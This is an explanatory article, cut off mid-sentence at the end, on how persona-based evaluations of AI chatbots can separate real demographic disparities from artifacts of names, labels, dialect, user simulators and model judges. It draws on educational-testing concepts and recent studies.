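# Telling real subgroup disparities from measurement artifacts in persona-based AI evaluations

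## How persona comparisons work and where a gap can come from

A persona-based evaluation tests whether an AI model treats people from different demographic groups differently. The testers invent users, called personas, and state or imply a group for each. They put the same questions to the model on behalf of each persona and compare scores for the replies. The subgroup gap is the observed difference in score between two persona groups, whatever its cause. Part of the gap may be a real disparity, meaning a difference in how the model treats the groups that the claim is about. Part may be an artifact, which comes from the test and would disappear with a better one. The test produces a single number that combines both parts, and most of the difficulty is in separating them.

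The design is older than language models. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, trace it to audit studies, in which social scientists vary a detail such as the name on an application and compare the responses. In a famous 2004 field experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan asked whether applicants named Emily and Greg are more employable than applicants named Lakisha and Jamal. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) describes a close adaptation of this method, in which AI models score CVs again after the researchers add names or stated attributes. The hiring audits recorded whether an employer called back, while a chatbot test has many more steps between the invented person and the score.

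### One test, step by step

In an invented example, an American insurer uses a chatbot to answer health questions. The insurer wants to know whether the chatbot gives Black users less safe advice than White users.

The testing team now needs a cue, which is text that signals a persona's group. It could be a name, a label ("User is a Black male"), a dialect or an earlier conversation. The team chooses first names and adds a line giving the user's name to the chatbot's memory, a format Tonneau and colleagues also used.

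The team then writes 200 items, each a test question or scenario that yields one score. One item might be about chest tightness on the stairs and another about doubling a dose of painkillers. The team gives each item to the chatbot twice, once under each kind of name, with the same wording in the opening question. Because health conversations run over several turns, a second language model, called the user simulator, plays the persona and writes the user's replies, such as when the chatbot asks how long the pain has lasted.

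The last component is the judge, which turns each response into a score. It can be a language model, a human rater or a keyword rule. Here a third language model reads each transcript and rates the safety of the advice from 1 to 7. The team averages the 200 scores for each group, gets 5.6 for the White personas and 5.2 for the Black ones, and reports a gap of 0.4. That gap depends on the judge and the earlier steps as well as on the chatbot.

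Real products are harder to test. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) describes an attempt to test consumer health chatbots with simulated users who differed in geography, browsing context, expressed beliefs and social circumstances. The researchers met five linked barriers. In scoring, for example, accuracy-based criteria missed tone, framing and omission, while a language model used as a judge might share the biases of the model under test. The researchers concluded that no reliable independent framework yet exists for examining these products in ordinary use.

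### The model's user, a role, or a rater

The insurer's personas stand for the chatbot's users. Other studies use "persona" for a role the model plays or for a rater whose judgments the model imitates, and a reader who skims can easily confuse these meanings.

In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2025) had five models play the roles of 627 invented women and fill in an established questionnaire on abortion stigma. Four of the five models gave Black personas higher scores than White ones for worry about other people's judgment, but among the clinic patients who had answered the original questionnaire, White patients scored higher. The researchers limit their claim to the generated answers and say that claims about human attitudes or safety in deployment need separate evidence. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a milder mismatch for personas used as survey respondents.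 Changing a persona's job role or education shifted the answers roughly as it does among humans, but changing gender had a small effect that was absent from the human data.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) examines whether adding a demographic profile to a judge model's prompt moves its judgments closer to those of the group's real members or further from them.

None of these results carries over to another use of personas. If a model playing a Black patient writes someone who expects to be judged, that result describes the portrayal, and the same model might give an actual Black patient exactly the advice it gives everyone else. A model could also play every role faithfully and still serve one group badly. When personas act as raters, the evaluation measures their agreement with human raters, and no one receives advice.

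The uses overlap in user simulators, which play a role so that the chatbot under test has a user. If a simulator writes Black patients as vaguer or more hesitant than they are, the chatbot's advice may get worse in response to behavior that few real patients would show.

### Three questions behind one gap

Even when the persona is the model's user, a gap can bear on three different questions, and "real disparity" means something different for each.

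In a persona comparison, the tester keeps the request fixed and changes only the information about group, such as a group label. A name can also convey group, to the extent that the model reads it that way. The real disparity here is only the change in the reply that this information causes. Test items need to be chosen carefully because a different answer is sometimes the right one. The health prompts that Tonneau and colleagues used, for example, cover only symptoms for which a physician judged that the recommendation to seek care does not depend on demographics.

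A persona comparison can also test what happens when a user writes as some members of a group write. Here, a real disparity means that the user gets worse help for the same need because of how they worded the request. When Tonneau and colleagues translated prompts into African American Vernacular English (AAVE), the text's reading level dropped by about 0.65 of a school grade, and they found that reading level by itself affects the models' answers. The influence of reading level is an artifact if the study is meant to measure the effect of a group label, but it may be part of the effect of writing in the dialect, provided that real speakers write that way. A comparison using AAVE also doesn't measure how models treat Black Americans as a whole, since not all of them speak AAVE and not all AAVE speakers are Black.

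The real disparity is the difference in outcomes between groups of actual users, who bring their own topics, phrasing, patience and medical history. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people to complete online retail tasks with an AI agent. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of AAVE, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. This is good evidence of unequal outcomes, but it cannot show whether dialect caused them, because race and dialect varied together and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

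A disparity of this last kind can exist even when the model treats everyone identically. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to health and finance questions and had a judge model score the same answers twice, once with no information about the user and once with a user profile. For highly vulnerable users, the typical score fell from 5 out of 7 without the profile to 3 with it.

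Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found something similar in real use. They analyzed 15,555 health conversations donated by a panel of ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Age made little difference when the judge saw only the recent exchange. When the judge also saw what each user had disclosed in earlier conversations, conversations from users aged 36 and over were 1.46 times as likely as those from 18-to-25-year-olds to cross into the high-risk band. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute this to disclosure rather than to differential treatment by the model, since older users had told ChatGPT about more chronic conditions and medications. Their explanation is plausible, but it is an inference because nobody reran the conversations with only the age changed.

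If they are right, a label swap on those conversations would find no disparity, even though the older users really do run a higher risk. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella would still fault the model for giving everyone the same advice, since in the high-risk cases they examined, the user had usually already disclosed the fact that made the advice dangerous.

### The gap as a sum

For bookkeeping, it helps to write the gap as a sum:

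$$
\text{gap} = \text{model behavior} + \text{cue} + \text{simulator} + \text{judge} + \text{sampling error}
$$

Every term on the right is a difference between the two groups, so the error cancels if a judge scores every reply half a point too low. But if the judge does this only with replies to Black personas, it creates a half-point gap even when there is no real difference between the groups.

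Of the insurer's 0.4 gap, the chatbot's response to race might account for 0.1. Another 0.1 might come from the cue, because the chosen names also suggest social class and the chatbot responds to that. The simulator might add 0.1 by writing vaguer follow-up messages for the Black personas, and the judge might add 0.05. Chance could account for the remaining 0.05. Testers don't observe these amounts directly. The amounts can also be negative, so a true difference of 0.3 and a judge error of −0.3 would produce no gap. Finding no gap therefore doesn't prove equal treatment.

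Sampling error is a separate source of gaps because models give different answers to the same input. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, changing the demographic details on CVs altered the shortlists of two GPT-6 models about as much as rerunning the test did, and for one of them less. The paper does not conclude that the models are unbiased, and variation that large could hide a real bias as easily as create the appearance of one.

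Which term is largest depends on the set-up. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared verdicts from repeated conversations between a simulated user and a model. Two runs with the same simulator agreed 79.1% of the time, and runs with different simulators agreed about 73% of the time, so most of the noise came from the conversation itself. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports the reverse for a test built on ten-turn therapy sessions with varied user profiles, where differences between judges were about ten times as large as any other source of noise. Neither result is about demographic gaps, and noise that affects both groups equally would cancel, but the contrast is reason enough for testers to measure the terms in their own set-up rather than borrow them from another study.

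The parts of the sum can interact. Suppose the insurer's team replaces the judge and the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The team then restores the old judge and replaces the simulator instead, and the gap again falls to 0.1. Replacing both also leaves 0.1, because the other 0.3 arose only when the old judge, which marks down vague conversations, scored the old simulator's vague messages. Adding the two corrections would count that 0.3 twice and remove 0.6 from a gap of 0.4.

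Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured interactions between judges and items in safety scoring, though without demographic groups. Across 141 items and three judge models, differences in judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Differences in strictness largely cancel out of a gap between groups if the same judges score both. Disagreement about particular items may not cancel, because Messing counts each prompt-response pair as an item, and two personas will often draw different responses to the same prompt.

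### Terms from educational testing

School testing faced this problem long before chatbot evaluation. Suppose two groups of pupils take a mathematics test and one group averages lower. The textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* lists possible explanations: the groups may differ in ability, some questions may measure an unintended skill that favors one group, or the test conditions may have differed. A better test could remove the last two causes, but it could not, and should not, remove a difference in ability.

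Mathematical ability in this example is a latent trait, the unobserved property that a set of items is meant to measure. Examiners infer it from answers to many questions. In the insurer's test, the latent trait is the chatbot's tendency to respond safely, and the two groups of pupils correspond to the same chatbot facing two sets of personas.

Impact is a difference between groups in the latent trait itself. If one school had no mathematics teacher for a year, its pupils may know less algebra, and a sound test will show it. (Usage varies. The textbook chapter applies "impact" to the observed difference, while *Score‐based tests for parameter instability in ordinal factor models* gives it the sense used here.)

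Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when an item scores differently for two groups even though they are matched on the latent trait. In *DIF Detection and Description*, Dorans and Holland (1992) describe the principle as the need to "compare the comparable". In an example from *DIF*, in the manual for the statistics software Stata, a test-taker from one group has a 0.73 chance of answering a question correctly, while one of the same ability from the other group has a 0.50 chance. *Child development with the D-score* gives the example of climbing stairs, a milestone for small children. A child who has had few stairs to practice on may fail it despite being as able as one who climbs them daily.

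Measurement invariance applies the same idea to a whole set of items. It holds when the set relates to the latent trait in the same way in every group, so that pupils of equal ability can expect the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the trait is a different thing in the two groups. To put both groups on one scale, testers use anchor items, which they assume work the same way in each group. A bare calculation such as 7 × 8 might serve as an anchor in a test that otherwise consists of word problems.

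A gap compares all pupils in one group with all pupils in the other, whereas DIF compares only pupils of equal ability. *Checking Equity* uses data from a biology test to illustrate that total scores can differ significantly between groups even when no item is biased. Total scores can also be equal when items are biased, if some items favor one group and others favor the second.

DIF also doesn't prove that a question is unfair. Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, written for the American test developer ETS, imagines a test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Matching pupils on their total score matches them mostly on algebra, so a fair geometry question can show DIF. Zieky's other example is a licensing exam for nurses, on which women may find a question about breast cancer easier than equally able men. The question is fair if every nurse ought to know the answer, but it might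 not be fair on a test of general knowledge.

Suppose one of the insurer's items, like the nursing question, asks how to tell whether a rash has become infected. Advice to look for redness works less well on dark skin. If the judge takes that into account, the item may show DIF, scoring lower for Black personas than the chatbot's general level of safety with them would predict. A team that deleted the item as defective would lose evidence of a real fault in the chatbot's advice.

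## Names, labels, dialects and chat histories as signals of group

The insurer's team signaled race with first names. Other common cues are labels, dialects and chat histories placed before the question. Most studies use one kind of cue and report the result as a finding about race, which is justified only if another cue would have produced the same result.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

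In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two checks on whether a measure captures what it should: convergent validity, meaning that different measures of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different things give different results. Tonneau and colleagues applied both checks to demographic cues. A typically Black name and the label "Black" should change a model's answers in similar ways if both work by signaling that the user is Black. The name should also have a different effect from a typically White name if the model treats the two groups differently.

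Both checks start from a baseline, which is the model's answer to a question with no cue at all. For question $i$, cue $c$ and group $g$, the shift is the average answer with the cue minus the average answer without it:

$$
d_{c,g}(i) = \bar{y}_{c,g}(i) - \bar{y}_{0}(i)
$$

Suppose a model recommends a doctor 60% of the time for tremors and 40% of the time for easy bruising when the prompt contains no group cue. With Black names, the figures rise to 66% and 41%, shifts of +6 and +1 percentage points. Repeating this over thousands of questions gives a list of shifts for Black names, and the same procedure gives lists for White names, Black labels and so on. To check convergent validity, testers correlate two lists for the same group under different cues, such as Black names and Black labels, and hope for a high correlation. To check discriminant validity, they correlate the Black and White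 lists under the same cue. A high correlation in this second test means the cue hardly separates the groups.

A correlation reflects the pattern of shifts across questions but not their average size. If the shift for Black personas were two points lower than the shift for White personas on every question, the two sets of shifts would correlate perfectly even though the model treated the groups differently. Testers therefore also need to look at the average gap under each cue.

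### Four cues and three models

Tonneau and colleagues put 14,440 questions to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2, building on a set from Kearney and colleagues. The questions asked whether to seek medical care, what starting salary to request, and whether something that happened to the user was illegal. The models had to answer with yes, no or a number, so the study needed no judge.

The names came from three published lists with little overlap. GPT-5 nano translated the questions into AAVE, and a native speaker reviewed the translations. The chat histories were real conversations from two datasets, PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset, whose participants had reported their race and gender. The labels came in 23 wordings.

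How the researchers signaled race changed the answers more than which race they signaled. The Black and White shifts in answers correlated at about 0.98 under the same cue, while shifts for the same race correlated at only about 0.66 across different cues. Versions of the same cue correlated most strongly, at 0.99 between name lists and 0.92 between the two sets of chat histories. Names and labels correlated fairly well, at 0.84. Chat histories correlated at about 0.7 with the other cues, and AAVE at about 0.49.

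Tonneau and colleagues interpret the 0.98 as a sign of weak discriminant validity, but a model that treats everyone alike would produce the same number. In Campbell and Fiske's setting, the researcher already knows that the two traits differ, whereas this test is meant to determine whether the model distinguishes the groups.

The way the correlations are calculated may also exaggerate the contrast. The researchers ran the two open models three times and GPT-5.2 once, so each question's baseline comes from at most three answers. They subtract this same noisy baseline for every list, which raises all the correlations. The AAVE figures come from equally few answers, whereas the shift for Black names is averaged over a hundred names per list, so random error lowers the AAVE correlations more than the name correlations.

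The average gaps are less affected by this problem, but they also vary by cue. Names and chat histories mostly showed little or no difference between Black and White users, while labels and AAVE often showed one. GPT-5.2's answers to the same legal questions were more favorable for Black users with some cues and less favorable with others, so a study that tested only one cue could have reported either result.

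### Whether the model picks up the cue

A cue can reveal how a model treats Black users only if the model detects it. Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to guess the race of the user behind each prompt and told it to answer "unknown" only if there was no signal at all. For each cue, the table shows the share of Black users the model identified as Black and the cue's effect on the prompt's reading level, measured in American school grades.

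| Cue | Black users identified as Black | Reading level compared with no cue |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.4% | +1.6 grades |
| AAVE | 14.8% | −0.7 grades |
| Name (three lists) | 4.8% to 11.5% | +1.1 to +1.3 grades |
| Chat history (two datasets) | 0.1% to 1.7% | +4.5 to +5.1 grades |

Low recognition dilutes a gap. With White names, Llama guessed "Black" at most 2% of the time, so swapping a White name for a Black one changed its guess in only about 3 to 10 cases out of a hundred. In the health questions, Llama recommended care about 6 points more often when it had guessed that the user was Black. If that guess were the only route from race to advice, a test with names would find a gap of 0.2 to 0.6 of a point, and most teams would report no difference. A test with labels would find nearly all of the 6 points. (The 6 points are only an association. The model's guesses weren't random, and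 whatever prompted them may have changed the advice in other ways.)

A model's stated guess about a user's group doesn't capture everything the model responds to, because it may react to a dialect without being able to name the group. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), a study of conversations about eating disorders, cites work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models responded to African American English with negative stereotypes and less favorable judgments even though nobody had mentioned race.

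For chat histories, though, tests of a more capable model and of models' internal activations gave similar results. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, which is much more capable than Llama 3.1 8B, to guess seven user attributes from a single real conversation. It did better than always naming the most common group for only two, gender and English proficiency. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two smaller models, which generally beat chance in some of the later layers but remained poor.

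Researchers who want a strong signal therefore tend to use labels. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the user state an identity outright, using a template that earlier work had found to convey identity reliably. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on a test of truthfulness varied by up to 3.8 points across 18 identities. However, few people state their religion or race before asking a factual question.

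Weaker cues tend to produce smaller gaps. When *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) replaced labels with culturally associated names, the net bias in decisions for or against the groups fell in most models. Either the models treat people more evenly when group membership is less obvious, or they did not infer the group from the names. Names can represent only some attributes, and results depend on which names are chosen, so *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) instead uses prompts that describe observable characteristics, such as wrinkles for age.

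The best signal to use depends on how a product gets information about its users. If the insurer's chatbot receives only an account name, a near-zero gap measured with names is the relevant result, even if the model just didn't associate the names with race. If the chatbot's memory might one day contain the line "User is a Black male", the result measured with labels matters too.

### High correlations and unstable gaps

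*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues on seven models, using more than 10 million responses. Four of the cues were names or labels, placed either in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or in the user's message. The other two were sets of chat histories, one from humans and one from a language model. Each persona had a single attribute, such as "Asian" or "non-binary". The 1,666 questions included requests for advice, medical claims to judge true or false, Reddit disputes where the model had to judge whether the user was at fault, and political writing. There were eight tasks and three attributes (gender, race or ethnicity, and age), so each cue could show a significant difference between groups in 24 comparisons.

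Names in the system prompt showed a difference in 1 of the 24 comparisons, and labels in the user's message showed one in 20. Human chat histories, which the researchers consider the most realistic cue, showed a difference in 9 of the 24. Another cue produced exactly the same significant differences in only two of those nine. Chat histories often gave Black personas higher scores than White ones, but labels reversed that order on the Reddit disputes and the political writing.

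Yet Weeber and colleagues found that the answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. Both findings can hold because they correlated the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated shifts from a baseline. Answers differ widely between questions under almost any cue, which keeps the correlation between them high. For example, a software engineer gets a higher salary recommendation than a receptionist under any name.

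An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that the rate of "yes" answers varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, that each cue adds shifts with a standard deviation of 6 points, and that the shifts under two cues have nothing to do with each other. The correlation between the answers is then

$$
r = \frac{30^2}{30^2 + 6^2} = \frac{900}{936} \approx 0.96
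$$

even though the correlation between the shifts is zero. (Weeber and colleagues used rank correlations, but the logic is the same.) Their own results fit this account. The correlations were highest for salaries, at over 0.98, where the job largely determines the answer. For true or false medical claims, they fell to between 0.73 and 0.90. A subgroup gap comes entirely from the small shifts, so a high correlation between answers says almost nothing about whether two cues will show the same gap.

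The counts of significant results also have weaknesses. Significance depends on the number of responses as well as the size of the difference, and responses that share a question or a persona aren't independent. For the chat histories, the researchers used only five conversations per persona and didn't match them by content, so a difference between Black and White personas could come from the topics of those ten conversations.

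The 20 out of 24 result for labels may also overstate how differently models treat groups. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat a stated identity as a request to tailor the answer. A user who says "I am 60" before asking about a symptom may be implying that age matters. Models advised older personas to seek care over 10 points more often and suggested salaries up to $5,000 higher for them, but only when the prompt stated their age. Part of such a gap is a reaction to the mention of the attribute, so users who never mention theirs won't experience that part.

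### Refusals under a stated identity and under dialect

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested whether models withhold help because of who users say they are or because of how they write. They gave two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In the label versions, the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the dialect versions, the user gave no introduction, and the instruction was in AAVE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The Wikipedia text stayed the same. The control was a Standard American English version with no introduction, which also represented White users in the dialect comparison.

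Qwen never refused, so the refusal results describe Gemma alone.

| Version | Rate at which Gemma gave no usable answer |
|---|---|
| Black label | 28.9% |
| White label | 20.7% |
| Singaporean label | 18.8% |
| AAVE, no label | 5.4% |
| Standard English, no label | 4.5% |
| Singlish, no label | 0.8% |

In a statistical model that allowed for differences between prompts, the Black label raised the rate by 7.5 points compared with the White label, while AAVE raised it by only 0.6 points compared with plain Standard English.

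The refusal rates support a narrower claim than Haq and Saldías's conclusion that stated identities trigger safety filters and dialects bypass them. AAVE did not lower refusals below the control, so there is no evidence that it bypassed a filter that Standard English users faced. The difference came from the introduction. Adding one with the word "White" raised the refusal rate by 16.2 points, and changing "White" to "Black" raised it by another 8.2. Only that last step compares prompts that differ in nothing but the group, and it is good evidence that the label affected Gemma. Singlish had a lower refusal rate than the control, but each version had only one wording, so the low rate could be due to the dialect or to that particular sentence.

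About 98% of the refusals were also evasions, such as requests for clarification or for the full prompt, which are understandable responses to half a sentence. Only 38 of the 1,743 were outright refusals, and the White label received the most of these, with 15 against 7 for the Black label. Haq and Saldías count both kinds because the user gets no answer either way. That is reasonable for a study of unequal service, where the 8.2-point difference still stands, but it makes the results weak evidence about safety filters.

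The quality measures changed much less. When Gemma and Qwen did answer, the similarity of their answers to the original Wikipedia text was about 0.008 lower with the Black label than with the White one. Typical similarity scores were around 0.88.

### What to hold constant

AAVE prompts also have a lower reading level than Standard English prompts. In regressions by Tonneau and colleagues, each additional grade of reading level is associated with Llama advising users to seek care 1.3 points less often, giving favorable legal answers 1.7 points less often, and recommending salaries $126 higher. By that estimate, the difference in reading level alone would lead Llama to recommend care about 0.8 of a point more often to a user writing in AAVE.

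The estimate is rough because much of the variation in reading level came from the type of cue. A chat history raises the reading level but also adds length and new topics, so the regression's estimate for reading level may include their effects. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) provide cleaner evidence in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* that style matters by itself. They had language models rewrite test questions in the styles of 1,200 invented people and checked that the answers still followed from the text. The scores of all ten tested models changed with the style, and some styles led to poor scores across most models.

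To learn how its chatbot reacts to race as a label, the insurer should compare AAVE with Standard English at the same reading level. If it wants to learn how people who write in AAVE fare, it should not control for reading level, because doing so could remove part of the effect it is trying to measure. But a machine translation of someone else's question can't show the reading level at which those people write.

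Tonneau and colleagues recommend using realistic cues and explicitly controlling for confounders, the other features that come along with a cue. These recommendations conflict, because more realistic cues carry more confounders, and each control makes a cue less like what real users write. In their work on chat histories, they could compare conversations that opened with the same request in the Community Alignment Dataset, but not in PRISM. Matching the opening request holds the initial topic fixed, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out any differences in the topics that groups bring to a chatbot.

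Neplenbroek and colleagues placed advice questions after tens of thousands of real conversations and found that the topic of a conversation predicted the advice far better than the user's demographic group did. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, while those about job searches or tight budgets led to lower ones. Differences between groups were often statistically significant but small. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups was $360 on average and $571 at most, while individual conversations could change a recommendation by up to $20,000.

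When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical models, the influence of demographic features fell by about 14% on average. But younger users talked about job searches more often, and the researchers think this helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. A model can therefore give young people worse advice even if it does not infer their age. The researchers call topic a proxy for group and point out that the resulting differences are real for the people who get the advice. A claim about outcomes should therefore include differences that arise through topic, whereas a claim about how the model responds to age should control for topic.

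Statisticians had this argument about Berkeley's graduate school, which in the 1970s admitted 44% of its male applicants and 35% of its female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments, because women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. One response is to hold department fixed and estimate the "direct effect" of sex on admission, which was roughly zero here. Another is to ask why women and men applied to different departments, and whether the university should have let the ones women applied to more often be so much harder to enter.

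### Whether race comes apart from its correlates

Some philosophers and legal scholars see a more basic problem than the choice of controls. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the idea of a "treatment effect of race", in which a researcher imagines changing only a person's race and attributes any difference in outcome to race. Most persona comparisons rely on this idea.

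Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, develop the objection for causal models. These models assume modularity, meaning that a researcher can change one causal link and leave the others as they were. To isolate the direct effect of sex on admission, for instance, the researcher must assume that sex would still be the same thing, with the same effects, if men and women chose the same subjects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption and explain why by comparing sex to religion. Suppose someone wants to measure the effect of being Catholic while controlling for belief in the resurrection, Sunday Mass and the authority of the pope. These beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is, as hydrogen is part of water, rather than separate things that Catholicism causes, even though some individual Catholics skip Mass. Without them, it is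 unclear what "Catholic" would refer to.

They argue that the same is true of sex and race. If being a woman were only a physical trait, like having attached earlobes, then rejecting women would be irrational or unkind, but it wouldn't be the special wrong called discrimination. It is discrimination because of how society treats women in many other areas of life, and careful researchers control for those same patterns. Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates an action. On this view, experiments can't detect discrimination without an account of what makes up the group and a moral argument about which treatment is unfair.

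If this is right, race has no pure effect, so a team can't get closer to one by matching its names on social class, its prompts on reading level and its conversations on topic. The matched personas may resemble very few actual Black users.

Experimenters reply that they change a decision-maker's perception of race, not anyone's actual race, by varying cues such as the name on a CV, and then measure the response. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), who question this approach, describe it as the predominant view in the literature on causal inference and say that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with racial discrimination.

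The reply works well for a narrow claim about a language model, because the tester controls every word of the input and the manipulation is exact. If changing "White" to "Black" in a memory line alters advice about chest pain, the insurer has found a fault it can fix without first settling what race is. But the reply doesn't justify calling the result "the effect of race". It assumes that the cue changes the race the model infers, and Llama's own guesses missed most Black users when the prompt didn't state their race. Different cues also give different results, as one would expect if each conveys a different part of what makes up the group.

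Another response is to let the correlates change along with the group. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) does this for individual complaints of discrimination and cites Kohler-Hausmann's critique as the reason. Older methods compare the complainant with similar people from the other group. This method first estimates what the complainant's characteristics would have been in the other group, then looks for people with a similar profile. For example, if a woman earns less because of her sex, the method would compare her loan application with those of men who earn more than she does. The method does not assume that everything else stays equal, but it only partly answers the critique because it still needs a causal model that separates sex from income.

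For the insurer, the equivalent would be to change the persona's wording, topics and medical history along with its race, by as much as they differ between real groups of users. The result would indicate how those users fare, but it couldn't show which change was responsible. The test would also require data on the real differences, which few teams have. Many instead ask a language model to write the persona, which replaces the real differences with ones the model generates.

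## Personas written and played by language models

A name or a label adds a few words to a prompt that the testers wrote. A user simulator writes nearly everything the chatbot reads, so if it writes differently when playing members of two groups, the chatbot receives different messages from each. Some of those differences may match how real members of the groups write, and the simulator may have introduced the rest.

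### From a profile to a conversation

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a test of how safely chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal, follows the usual steps. It starts with 100 profiles. Each lists demographic details, such as age and financial stress, and clinical ones, such as the level of suicide risk and how openly the person discloses it. Language models then suggest biographical details and characteristic phrases, which clinicians check. Another model, given a system prompt to play the user described, exchanges up to 30 turns with the chatbot under test.

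Persona profiles determine which attributes occur together. VERA-MH fixes the share of personas at each risk level and assigns the other characteristics at random, so no age group is riskier by design (though with only 100 personas, one may be by chance). This suits comparisons in which only the group should vary, but it is a poor basis for claims about outcomes among real users, whose age and risk may well be related. Sharma and colleagues faced a similar limit in their study of abortion stigma. They matched their 627 personas to the original patients on each attribute separately, but couldn't match the combinations because the original study had not published them.

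The backstory adds details that the profile leaves out, such as a job, a family or a reason for the distress, and these details can be stereotyped. If the model gives most of its Hispanic personas a large family and most of its White ones a stressful office job, the chatbot will respond to the family and the job as well as to the ethnicity.

The simulator prompt adds instructions beyond the persona description. Sharma and colleagues told their models to simulate a "thoughtful, emotionally aware woman". When they removed the phrase, the main patterns kept their direction but some changed in size. A phrase given to every persona can still change the gap between groups, because it may move one group's answers further than another's.

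More problems can arise during the conversation. Early VERA-MH simulators wrote several grammatically perfect paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues then told the simulator to leave when more useful information seemed unlikely, and many conversations ended in apparent frustration. That may be more realistic, but if a simulator ends conversations sooner when it plays one group, the chatbot has fewer turns to help that group. A simulator can also drift out of its role, repeat itself, or start answering like an AI assistant.

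Testers sometimes check whether the simulator can identify the attributes in its assigned profile. The models that Sharma and colleagues used could do this at least 96.5% of the time. That rules out one kind of failure, but a model can correctly give its persona's age as 17 and still write unlike a real 17-year-old.

### One rule, two scores

Suppose the insurer's chatbot gives every user who mentions suicidal thoughts a crisis line in its next reply and urges them to call. In one test item, the persona first complains of bad sleep and is meant to reveal suicidal thoughts later. The judge scores the conversation 7 if the chatbot gives the crisis advice by its third reply and 4 if it does so later.

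The simulator reveals the thoughts by the third message in 80% of conversations with White personas and 50% of those with Black personas. The average scores are then

$$
\text{White: } 0.8 \times 7 + 0.2 \times 4 = 6.4 \qquad \text{Black: } 0.5 \times 7 + 0.5 \times 4 = 5.5
$$

The measured gap is 0.9, even though the chatbot gave the right advice immediately after every disclosure. If the judge counted the replies between disclosure and advice, there would be no gap.

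That correction would be a mistake if real Black users also mention such thoughts later. A chatbot that waits for users to volunteer the information would then serve Black users worse, and a claim about outcomes should include the 0.9. The transcripts can't settle this, because it depends on how real users behave.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a simulated user's behavior can change a safety result. It used 106 clinician-written scenarios about users aged 13 to 17. Each conversation runs to a chosen point, such as the chatbot's suggestion to tell a parent. The test then copies the conversation and continues each copy with a different reply from the teenager. The copies are identical up to that point, so a difference in the chatbot's later failures comes from the teenager's behavior or from chance.

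Across 18 chatbots, failures on emotional dependence were 17.6 percentage points more common when the teenager declined outside help than when they accepted it. When the teenager pushed back on a limit the chatbot had set, failures on mental-health diagnosis rose by 11.8 points. The amount the teenager disclosed made less difference on these criteria, so late disclosure may not be the most damaging artifact of this kind.

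SAFE-Teen indicates how large an artifact could be, although it doesn't compare demographic groups. If a simulator declined help in 60% of one group's conversations and 40% of another's, the first group would have about $0.2 \times 17.6 \approx 3.5$ points more failures on emotional dependence, even if the chatbot treated both groups the same. A system prompt about teenage users cut the effect of declining help from 17.6 points to 1.6, which would shrink this artifact to 0.3. The same simulator can therefore distort the results for one chatbot far more than for another.

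The branching method also suggests a remedy. The insurer's team can assign when a persona discloses or declines help, rather than letting the simulator decide, and use the same mix of these behaviors for both groups.

### How the prompt changes the portrayal

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested whether the format of a persona prompt affects how models portray a group. They had five open models play 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity, using nine prompt types that combined three ways of assigning the role with three ways of signaling the group. They assigned the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") or through a short interview in which the persona states its identity. They signaled the group with a title and surname, a plain description, or a category label such as "a person of gender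 'female'".

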